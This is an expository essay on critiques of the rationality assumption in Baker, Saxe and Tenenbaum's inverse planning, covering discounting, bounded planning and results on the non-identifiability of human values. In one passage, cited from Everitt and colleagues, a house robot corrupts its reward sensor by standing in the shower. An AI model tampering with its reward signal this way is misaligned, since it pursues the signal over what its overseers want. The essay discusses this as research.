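# Critiques of the rationality assumption in Chris L. Baker's inverse planning

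## What does Baker's inverse planning assume about rationality?

Inverse planning is a theory of how people infer each other's goals from their actions. A man who sees his neighbour hurry towards the bus stop with a suitcase assumes that she is going somewhere and has picked a reasonable way of getting there, then asks which destination would explain her hurry. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled this reasoning mathematically and compared the model's predictions with the judgements of people watching shapes move through mazes.

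Chris L. Baker, the first author of that paper in the journal *Cognition*, was a doctoral student of Joshua Tenenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Baker's thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), extended the approach from goals to beliefs and social relations such as chasing and fleeing.

Critics object to the assumption that people plan roughly rationally. People hold false beliefs, give in to temptation and run out of time to think, so an observer who treats every action as a reasonable attempt to reach a goal may infer goals that those people do not have. A psychology experiment can show whether people interpret one another by assuming rationality without showing whether that assumption correctly identifies what others want.

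### The maze model

Before Baker's model, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people expect one another to pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. The psychologists Gergely and Csibra found a similar expectation in infants too young to talk. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the experiment in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer when the circle took the same curved path than when it went straight, as though the unnecessary detour surprised them. Infants who had first seen the curved path with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths.

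Baker and colleagues wanted to predict how confident people are when they guess someone's goal, as well as which goal they guess. Their setting is a grid with walls and a few marked possible goals. The *state* is the position of everything in the grid, including the person (in the experiments, an "alien" drawn as a small circle). The *actions* are a step in any of eight directions, or staying put. Each action has a *cost*, which is 1 for a straight step or standing still and √2 for a diagonal step. The costs stop when the alien reaches its goal.

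Those costs, together with the goal that ends them, form the *reward function*: a numerical statement of how good each action is for a person in each situation, which stands for what the person values. A *policy* is a full description of what the person does in every situation. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. A perfect planner would always take a shortest route. Baker and colleagues chose a more forgiving one, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

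P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the action)

The expected value of an action is the negative of the expected total cost of reaching the goal after taking that action. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. This assumption is called *noisy rationality*, Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) still use it in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, which studies how observers interpret whole-body actions such as stacking blocks and jumping between platforms. They make the probability of a plan fall exponentially with the energy it takes.

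The second step runs the planner backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

A goal gains credit if it would have made the observed actions likely, and if the observer thought it plausible to begin with.

Suppose a person stands in a corridor with goal A four squares to the left and goal B four squares to the right, and the observer thinks the two goals equally likely. For someone who wants A, a step left is worth −4, because reaching A takes that step and three more. A step right is worth −6, because it takes one step and leaves five to walk back. This example ignores standing still and any later slips. With β = 2, a person who wants A steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.98, and a person who wants B does so with probability 0.02. An observer who sees one step left should therefore assign A a probability of 0.98. With β = 0.5, the same step raises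 the probability of A to only 0.73, and a second step left raises it to 0.88.

So the formula allows for mistakes, but it assumes that each is independent of the last and that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones. Such mistakes average out over many observations, but habitual ones do not. If someone who wants A takes the wrong first step in this corridor on ten separate days, an observer using β = 0.5 arrives at odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of B.

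### What the experiments measured

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool watched 99 short animations of aliens moving through a maze with three marked goals. The maze contained a wall, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differ in the goals an alien may have, and with the rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards.

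The second experiment also had 16 participants, who saw the whole path before judging which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien to the same end point. They then judged whether, from a new starting place, it would take the direct route or one passing through a spot that might have been a subgoal. The figures below are cross-validated correlations with participants' average answers, meaning the researchers fitted each model on some of the animations and scored it on the others.

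| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals on the way to a final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column on its own is weak evidence for something as elaborate as inverse planning, because the rule of thumb trails the best model by only a hundredth. Better evidence comes from a subset of the animations in which an alien walked around a wall with a gap in it. The alien's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but it would have gone through the gap if it had wanted B. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule of thumb, which uses only the last step, predicted about equal ratings.

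Baker and colleagues argue that people choose the type of goal to fit what they are watching. This is their reply to the possible objection that a different model matched the participants best in the third experiment. In each experiment, the model that best matched the participants also made the aliens' paths most probable, so an ideal learner would have switched models in the same way.

The fitted β reflects how erratic participants expected the aliens to be, and it varied tenfold between experiments. For the best-performing models, it was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The second experiment used paths from the first, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the drop in β may be partly due to the second experiment's cover story, which told participants that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

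### Noise or a richer goal

The single-goal model can explain a detour only as noise. That is why it fitted the first experiment best at a β of just 0.5, and why it failed outright in the third, where it always predicted the direct route no matter how often the alien had taken a detour. A model that includes subgoals can explain the detour as deliberate.

A long enough list of subgoals can reproduce any path exactly, in which case no action counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues limit this with the Bayesian Occam's razor. There are many more complicated goals than simple ones, so each complicated goal starts with a small share of the prior probability and is favored only if it makes the observed path much more likely. In their example, one small deviation on a commuter's way home probably doesn't indicate a subgoal. But if the commuter goes several blocks out of the way at the same corner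 every week, and also passes that corner when coming home from the doctor, there is probably a shop there.

Participants in the third experiment reasoned this way, inferring a subgoal more readily when the detour was long and when paths from different starting points passed through the same spot. The rule is sensible, but the preference for simple goals comes from the observer's prior. The path fits both "wanted to go home and wandered" and "wanted to go home by way of that corner", and the observer chooses between them based on which goals and how much wandering they expect. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later formalised this dependence, proving that behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality.

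### Onlookers' judgements and true goals

The correlations above measure how closely each model agreed with the participants, not whether the participants were right. The aliens were circles on paths that the researchers had drawn, so they had no minds for anyone to be right about. A correlation of 0.97 means that the model and the participants reached nearly the same conclusions from the same evidence. The correlation would be just as high if both would misread a real person in the same way.

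Agreement with observers' judgements is the proper test for a theory of human judgement, but relying on it becomes a problem when the model is used for another purpose. Computer scientists had been working on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, since at least 2000, and the *Cognition* paper treats its own method as the same kind of inference. But an engineer who wants a machine to learn what a person values needs that person's actual reward function, and agreement with observers doesn't show that the model has found it.

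Baker and colleagues concede in their conclusion that human action is "perhaps even irrational in many situations", and offer two explanations for why a rational model still matches onlookers' judgements so well. Navigation may be a favourable case because humans evolved both to perform it and to interpret it nearly optimally. Alternatively, the mind's model of other people may be simpler than the people it describes, as everyday intuitions about moving objects are simpler than physics. People judging movement through a maze would be mostly right under the first explanation but could be consistently wrong under the second, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

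Baker and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test their psychological claim. They built the costs of movement and noisy action choice into the model, but left direct tests of whether observers assume either one to future work. They also leave open whether observers hold a theory that other people are rational or simply apply their own planning machinery to another person's situation. In the second case, observers assume that the other person plans as they do, which is an assumption of rationality only to the extent that the observers themselves are rational.

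### False beliefs, rational plans

In the 2009 model, the alien knows the whole maze. Baker's later work dropped this assumption. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) asked people to judge what a hungry student believed as well as what the student wanted. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots on a campus, and a building hides one of the spots. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appears, most people conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find that truck behind the building.

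To reproduce this judgement, Baker and colleagues represented the student's beliefs as probabilities over what might be parked where, and inferred beliefs and desires together. The model's estimates correlated with those of 16 participants at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. When the model instead assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11.

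The model therefore allows the student to have false beliefs but not to reason badly. The student may be wrong about the trucks because they can't see around the corner, but they update on whatever comes into view by Bayes' rule, then plan by the same softmax formula as before. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) state as principles of the model that perception, inference and planning are each rational, and that β alone covers departures from the ideal.

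Five of the 78 food-truck scenarios do not fit the rationality assumption. The student took the long way round the building to check the far spot when a shorter way was open, and no combination of beliefs and desires makes that efficient. In the 2011 paper, these trials account for most of the largest disagreements between model and participants. The 2017 paper leaves them out and analyses the 73 scenarios that have a rational interpretation. This is defensible in a study of how people read sensible behaviour, but it means that the good fit reported there (0.91 for desires, 0.78 for beliefs) comes from cases selected to suit the assumption.

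Evidence suggests that observers allow for more error than this. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) reports that a model fits people's inferences about goals better when it allows the person observed to have mistaken goals and make flawed plans, as well as slip in carrying them out. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), which Baker co-authored, points out that much human action is habit, and that an observer who always reads it as planning would be mistaken.

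The 2017 paper ends on the same difficulty. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people violate the rules of expected-utility maximisation. Baker and colleagues argue that these findings are striking because observers expect rationality and over-attribute it, to themselves as well as to others. If that is right, it supports inverse planning as a model of how people interpret behaviour, but it also makes the method a poor guide to what people want when they plan badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took up this criticism in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

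## What goes wrong when people are ignorant, inconsistent or short of time to think?

Someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette does not fit Baker's formula. Random error can explain an occasional cigarette, but not thousands of them, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the smoker prefers smoking. The observer will predict the smoker's behaviour well but misjudge what the smoker values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They argue that human errors are systematic, and that an observer who treats them as random may decide that a person doesn't want something when in fact a bias keeps the person from choosing it.

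Evans and Goodman had worked with Baker on a 2009 paper about inferring whether one agent is helping or hindering another. They name inverse planning as their starting point and aim to repair it. They keep Bayes' rule and the softmax formula but use a different planner, in which the agent can hold false beliefs, as Baker's hungry student could, and can also give in to temptation.

### A planner that gives in

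The temptation comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the person now, so they take $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they would rather wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

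The same reversal can happen on a walk. Suppose k = 1, a donut worth 6 is three steps away, and a vegetarian meal worth 10 is two steps further along the same road.

| Steps walked | Felt value of the donut | Felt value of the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| 1 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 |
| 2 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 |
| 3 (at the donut shop) | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |

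The walker sets out for the meal but eats the donut. An observer whose model has no discounting sees only that the walker could have had either and took the donut. If β = 1, someone who valued the meal at 10 and the donut at 6 would stop at the shop about 2% of the time. Each stop therefore makes the observer more certain of the wrong preference. One stop favours the opposite preference by about 55 to 1, and three stops favour it by about 160,000 to 1.

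People differ in whether they see the reversal coming. Evans and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between *Naive* planners, who assume they will weigh things later as they do now, and *Sophisticated* planners, who correctly predict their own weakness. In their example, Alice is Naive. She takes the shortest path to the Vegetarian Cafe, passes close to a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A Sophisticated planner can still end up at the donut shop. With the numbers in the table, even one extra step cuts the felt value of the meal to 10/7 (about 1.43), so a Sophisticated walker would head for the donut from the start. If the meal were worth 14, the walker would accept up to three extra steps.

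Formally, the value of action a in state s, as seen from d steps beforehand, is:

value(a; s, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[value(a′; s′, d + 1)]

Here R is the reward function, and the second term is the expected value of the next action, a′, in the next state, s′. The Naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, so it expects a coming temptation to be as weak as it seems from a distance. The Sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero when predicting a′. Both planners use a delay of zero when they actually choose, so only the Sophisticated one predicts its own actions correctly. The model represents ignorance as Baker's food-truck model did, using the probabilities the person assigns to, for example, which restaurants are open.

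The observer then infers all the unknowns at once: the reward function, the person's initial beliefs, k, β (which Evans and colleagues write as α), and whether the person is Naive, Sophisticated or not a discounter. Each unknown has a uniform prior over a limited range.

The donut chain had another branch nearer Alice's starting point, so her route was inefficient whether she wanted a donut or a vegetarian meal. Either she acts very erratically or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the meal enough to set out for it, but not so much that she would walk past the donut shop. In the simplified example above, that means a value between 9 and 18.

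Beth's detour also leads past a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The path alone doesn't show whether she was avoiding donuts or looking for noodles, and the model returns a probability for each explanation.

### Testing the model on onlookers

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two episodes in which the same character had gone efficiently to the Vegetarian Cafe. They rated four explanations for the path on a scale from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it.

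The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the ready-made explanations. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of a path like Alice's, and 40 did so for one like Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Those explanations were also more probable under the model, because temptation fits such paths only within a narrow range of values. So people think of temptation unprompted, but it was the leading explanation only when they already knew what the character liked.

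The third experiment comes closest to the case of the smoker. Fifty people watched one character choose the donut chain twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the cafe, and 54% of the participants also judged that the character preferred it.

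The 54% result is weak support because Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of ±7 percentage points, which gives an interval of 47% to 61% that includes an even split. The usual formula for 50 people gives a wider margin of about ±14 points. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is a degree of belief and 54% is a share of yes-or-no answers. If all 50 people had held a belief of 0.59, they could all have answered "the cafe". The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises as the observer expects less noise.

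The experiments suggest that noisy rationality is too simple an account of how people interpret each other, because onlookers don't treat every departure from the best route as a random slip. But the characters, like Baker's aliens, had no real preferences, so the experiments can't test whether onlookers infer preferences correctly. Evans and colleagues justify the comparison with human judgments by assuming that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings, and they list finding a different standard as a priority for later work.

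### When the discount curve is known

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards may still be unable to tell what would be best for that person. They study *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

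They illustrate the reversal with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards +30, with k = 1. From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a Naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the same person goes home. A Sophisticated person foresees this and never buys. Under exponential discounting, where value shrinks by the same proportion at every step, preferences never reverse, so Naive and Sophisticated planners would behave identically.

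The ambiguity arises because softmax choice depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available at a given moment. Suppose a second gym member enjoys owning a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). Both this person and the Naive member value buying 1 more than staying at home, and exercising 1 less than going home, so they behave identically at every β. Without discounting, though, the Naive member would be best off exercising, for a total of 13, while the second would be best off buying the membership and never using it. A friend who saw only this behaviour could not tell whether encouraging the person to exercise would help them.

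Skalse and Abate show that in almost any environment where every episode must end, any true reward function has such a double. The second reward function produces the same behaviour but recommends a different policy under exponential discounting, unless the exponential rate happens to match the person's discounting over the first step. The theorem concerns one environment at a time, and behaviour in a second environment can help tell the two reward functions apart. If the benefits of exercise came one step later, the value of exercising would fall from −1 to −6 for the first gym member and stay at −1 for the second. An observer like the one Evans and colleagues describe can also use a prior to pick between the two, but the choice then depends on the prior rather than on the behaviour.

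The discount curve may not describe impatience. The economics paper *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* presents evidence that people discount money hyperbolically because delayed payoffs are hard to evaluate. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers made the choices more complex, and it appeared almost unchanged in similar calculations with no delay. If this holds beyond money, a large k may often mean that someone found the problem difficult, and a model that treats it as weakness to temptation misidentifies the person's error.

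### When planning itself is costly

A different objection to inverse planning comes from *bounded rationality*, which means choosing sensibly within limits of time, attention, memory and computation. Thinking ahead takes effort, so a person may fail at something they badly want because they stopped planning too soon. Softmax choice doesn't capture this, because it models the person as having worked out the value of every action and then made a mistake in acting on those values.

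Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), an MIT group that included Baker's former supervisor, Tenenbaum, proposed an early alternative in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They modelled people who plan a little, act and then plan again. In the model, a person searches ahead until a randomly drawn budget runs out, then follows the most promising partial plan. They search again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

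The observer's side of the method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Each new action adds weight to the guesses that predicted it. When a guessed plan runs out, the observer extends it with another short search, which also avoids having to solve the whole problem for every possible goal in advance.

In one test, a character in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses its first key on the nearest door, not realising that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. The method still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because a short-sighted planner who wanted it might well do this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method's guesses with those of eight people on ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.51 for inverse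 planning with softmax noise. The softmax version did badly when characters turned back, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely accident.

They also ran the method on paths produced by five people, which tests it against real goals, not just onlookers' opinions. Three-quarters of the way through, its top guess was right 79% of the time with three possible gems and 73% with five possible words. These results are encouraging, but the sample was very small and the observer knew the short list of goals beforehand. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, dropped the short list and let the goal be any English word that the available blocks could spell. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) still relies on the search method to model human observers.

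The observer in the 2020 model has a fixed assumption about how persistently the person is likely to plan. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024) instead infer the amount of computation together with the goal. Their models matched or beat softmax models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant and predicting human chess moves. The inferred budgets also correlated with chess players' skill, which suggests that the budgets measure something real about the players.

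A driver may skid on ice because they never noticed it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans as though only some of the objects on the road existed. The driver tends to pick a set of objects that leads to good driving, with a penalty of 1 for each object kept in mind. Personal biases, such as a habit of ignoring ice, also affect the choice. The observer looks for the biases that make the observed driving most probable.

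Banerjee and colleagues then applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to the same 100 drives by a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. The fitted model could include a liking for ice, and its noise and discount rate could also vary. The best fit was still poor. The original driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted one crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. So a false reward function can't always reproduce the effects of inattention, even when the only aim is to predict behaviour.

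In a simple grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method estimated biases about cones and ice well but biases about parked cars poorly, because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their biases. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by selecting the situations in which a person's planning limits would show most clearly. Banerjee and colleagues also recovered biases from simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving for each.

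All of this assumes that the observer already knows the driver's reward function. The researchers also supplied the list of possible biases and fixed the driver's attention at the start of each trip. The method infers errors from known values, whereas someone studying the smoker would need to infer both the errors and the values. No one has yet tried the method on human drivers.

Standard methods for inferring a reward function assume that people look ahead indefinitely. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption when they infer a reward function from human behaviour in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They train several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then fit a rule that blends these planners according to the situation. For example, a pedestrian might think two steps ahead beside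 a moving car and ten on the pavement.

They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The figures below give the share of held-out actions each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| State-dependent foresight | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

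Assuming limited foresight clearly improves on the standard method's predictions. Plain imitation predicts better still, but it does not infer what people want. The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. They correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, nearly as closely as the rewards from two training runs of the new method correlated with each other. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from a better planner, with little sign that the method learned something different about people's values.

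There is mixed evidence that the inferred foresight reflects a real trait. People whose depth of planning varied less reported more anxiety, but the link weakened and lost statistical significance once Kim and colleagues controlled for task score. More impulsive people shifted towards deeper planning near other cars on the highway. When crossing the road, they shifted towards shallower planning near cars, though this result was less certain. The measure of the highway shift was also inconsistent between training runs.

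Kim and colleagues never observe how far ahead people are thinking, so they must assume that the same reward function applies at every planning depth, that people plan to one of a few fixed depths, and that the situation determines the mix of depths. They accept that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because different combinations of reward function and planning method can produce the same behaviour.

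## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from how they err?

Kim and colleagues had to assume something about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every method of this kind must do the same, because even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not determine what they want or how they choose actions to get it.

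Their paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning and does not cite Baker, but the proof applies to inverse planning too. Baker's softmax formula supplies a planner. An observer who doesn't know how the person plans has to average over the possibilities instead:

P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The observer has to supply P(p), the probability that the person plans in way p, before the behaviour can count as evidence about the reward function R. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper was published, noted that the paper's setup is general enough to cover Bayesian inverse planning.

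### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Their argument therefore does not depend on a shortage of data. A *decomposition* of π is a planner p, however strange, and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem also states the converse, that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true almost by definition.

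The planner in the proof is absurd, but more plausible planners cause the same problem. Suppose a person always picks cake over salad, and a host wants to serve whichever dish this guest values more. At least four decompositions fit this behaviour. The last column gives the *regret* of serving cake, which is the value the guest loses compared with the better dish.

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of salad | Why the guest picks cake | Regret of serving cake |
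|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the highest value | 1 | 0 | 1 is more than 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest value | −1 | 0 | −1 is less than 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent: takes cake regardless | 0 | 0 | Values play no part | 0 |
| Tempted: adds 0.8 to cake, then takes the highest | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 is more than 1 | 0.6 |

The tempted planner crudely resembles the discounting model of Evans and colleagues, and it matches how a friend might describe someone who is trying to eat better. The friend could add that the guest orders salad whenever the restaurant takes orders a day ahead, but a greedy planner can explain this too. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, so it can favour cake at the table and salad ordered in advance. A greedy planner with this reward function reproduces the guest's behaviour perfectly without attributing any weakness to the guest.

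This makes the problem worse than the one Skalse and Abate found. In their gym example, an observer could use a second environment to tell two reward functions apart because the observer already knew how the person discounted future rewards. Here, even knowing the person's behaviour in every environment doesn't help the observer separate what the person wants from how they err.

To gauge the possible damage, Armstrong and Mindermann cite *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and registers maximum reward. If the robot can't rule out any kind of corruption, it can't exclude the possibility that the shower really is good and baking cakes is bad. Everitt and colleagues proved that in such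 a case every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible.

Their proof compares each reward function with its opposite, and it carries over to the observer of a person. Let M be the best total reward that any policy could earn under R, m the worst, and G what the machine's chosen policy earns. Its regret under R is M − G. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the machine earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. By Theorem 1, the observed behaviour is compatible with both R and −R. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound:

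max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In this formula, π is the policy the machine follows, and π′ ranges over all the policies it could have followed. If each of the host's two dishes can be worth anything from −1 to 1, the greatest possible regret is 2, and the host risks that much by always serving cake or always serving salad. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, which is the lowest limit the host can achieve.

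The bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, and it doesn't measure how likely that case is. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. A NIPS reviewer thought Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch result was too similar to Everitt and colleagues' result to count as new, and advised the pair to emphasise simplicity.

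### Why simpler explanations do not help

An observer can usually get around results like Theorem 1 by preferring simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Baker's observers already prefer simple goals, but the planner is fixed in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the preference to the planner and the reward function together. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

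Every decomposition contains the policy, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and read off the result. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest decomposition. Short programs also work in the other direction, turning the policy into any of the first three decompositions in the cake example:

- For the indifferent planner, wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
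- For the greedy planner, give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else.
- For the anti-greedy planner, take the greedy pair and reverse the sign of both halves.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these decompositions *degenerate*. Each one is the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is within some constant c of the simplest decomposition's (Proposition 7).

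Proposition 8 concerns sensible decompositions as well as degenerate ones. The negative of a planner p, written −p, reverses the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. For the tempted guest, the negated values are −0.4 for cake and −1 for salad. The negated planner turns these back into 0.4 and 1, adds 0.8 to cake and picks cake as before. But a host going by the original values should serve salad, while one going by the negated values should serve cake. The extra minus signs add almost no code, so the two decompositions are about equally complex.

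Both propositions depend on the programming language. They would fail in a language invented to abbreviate the sensible decomposition to a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the operations above are short, and they leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit of program, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter is favoured by about 1,000 to 1. The propositions prove that a sensible decomposition can't be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c, but it could still be simpler by up to c.

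Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate decompositions near the minimum. Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent planner, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions, but an observer could get around this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

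The argument so far leaves open that the sensible decomposition is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture (Conjecture 9) and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. They call a decomposition "sensible" if it agrees with human judgements about who is being rational, but they don't define this formally. They point out that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

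Their main argument is that a sensible decomposition contains a great deal of detail about error. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail, since under the greedy planner, for example, nobody ever makes a mistake.

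They also argue that this detail isn't present in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and people who heard an argument about the rational choice between gambles sometimes reversed their opinion. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

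### The comparison with physics

Critics object that this reasoning would also defeat the search for physical laws. A physicist who knew the complete history of the universe would want to split it into laws and starting conditions, but this split also has degenerate versions. One has an empty starting condition and a single law that this exact history happens. Another makes the whole history the starting condition and has laws that do nothing. Short programs can build both versions from the history, so both are nearly as simple as the best physics could be.

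The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to physics. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the history of events lacks (such as what would have happened under different conditions), and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet few people would conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics.

The critics have a further point, which I think is the better one, about what the shortest program for a person's behaviour looks like.

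Every degenerate decomposition consists of the policy and a wrapper around it. If the shortest way to generate the policy is to work out what the person wants and then apply their biases, the shortest degenerate programs contain the sensible decomposition and are longer than it by the length of the wrapper. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest of all, however complicated it was, and Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold.

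A reader's comment under a post titled *Learning human preferences* illustrates this possibility with hockey teams, which switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who describes what each team wants separately from how it plays has to change only which net each team is attacking, while someone who describes only the players' movements has to rewrite almost everything.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers the comparison with physics by imagining a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity, but an engineer could use either one and get the same results. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine would act very differently depending on which account it used. In an example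 from the comments, a machine might decide that people drink coffee by mistake, or that they avoid heroin by mistake, and both accounts can fit everything people do.

The critics can reply that physicists not only make predictions but also ask what would have happened if the world had been different, and for that they need the right split between laws and starting conditions. Under the theory with the empty start and the single law, changing the start changes nothing, so publishing nuclear launch codes would have been harmless. Defenders of the conjecture accept this, but think simplicity is more likely to identify the right split in physics. The universe seems to run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting conditions, whereas there is little reason to expect a brain to contain a reward function and a separate mechanism for maximising it.

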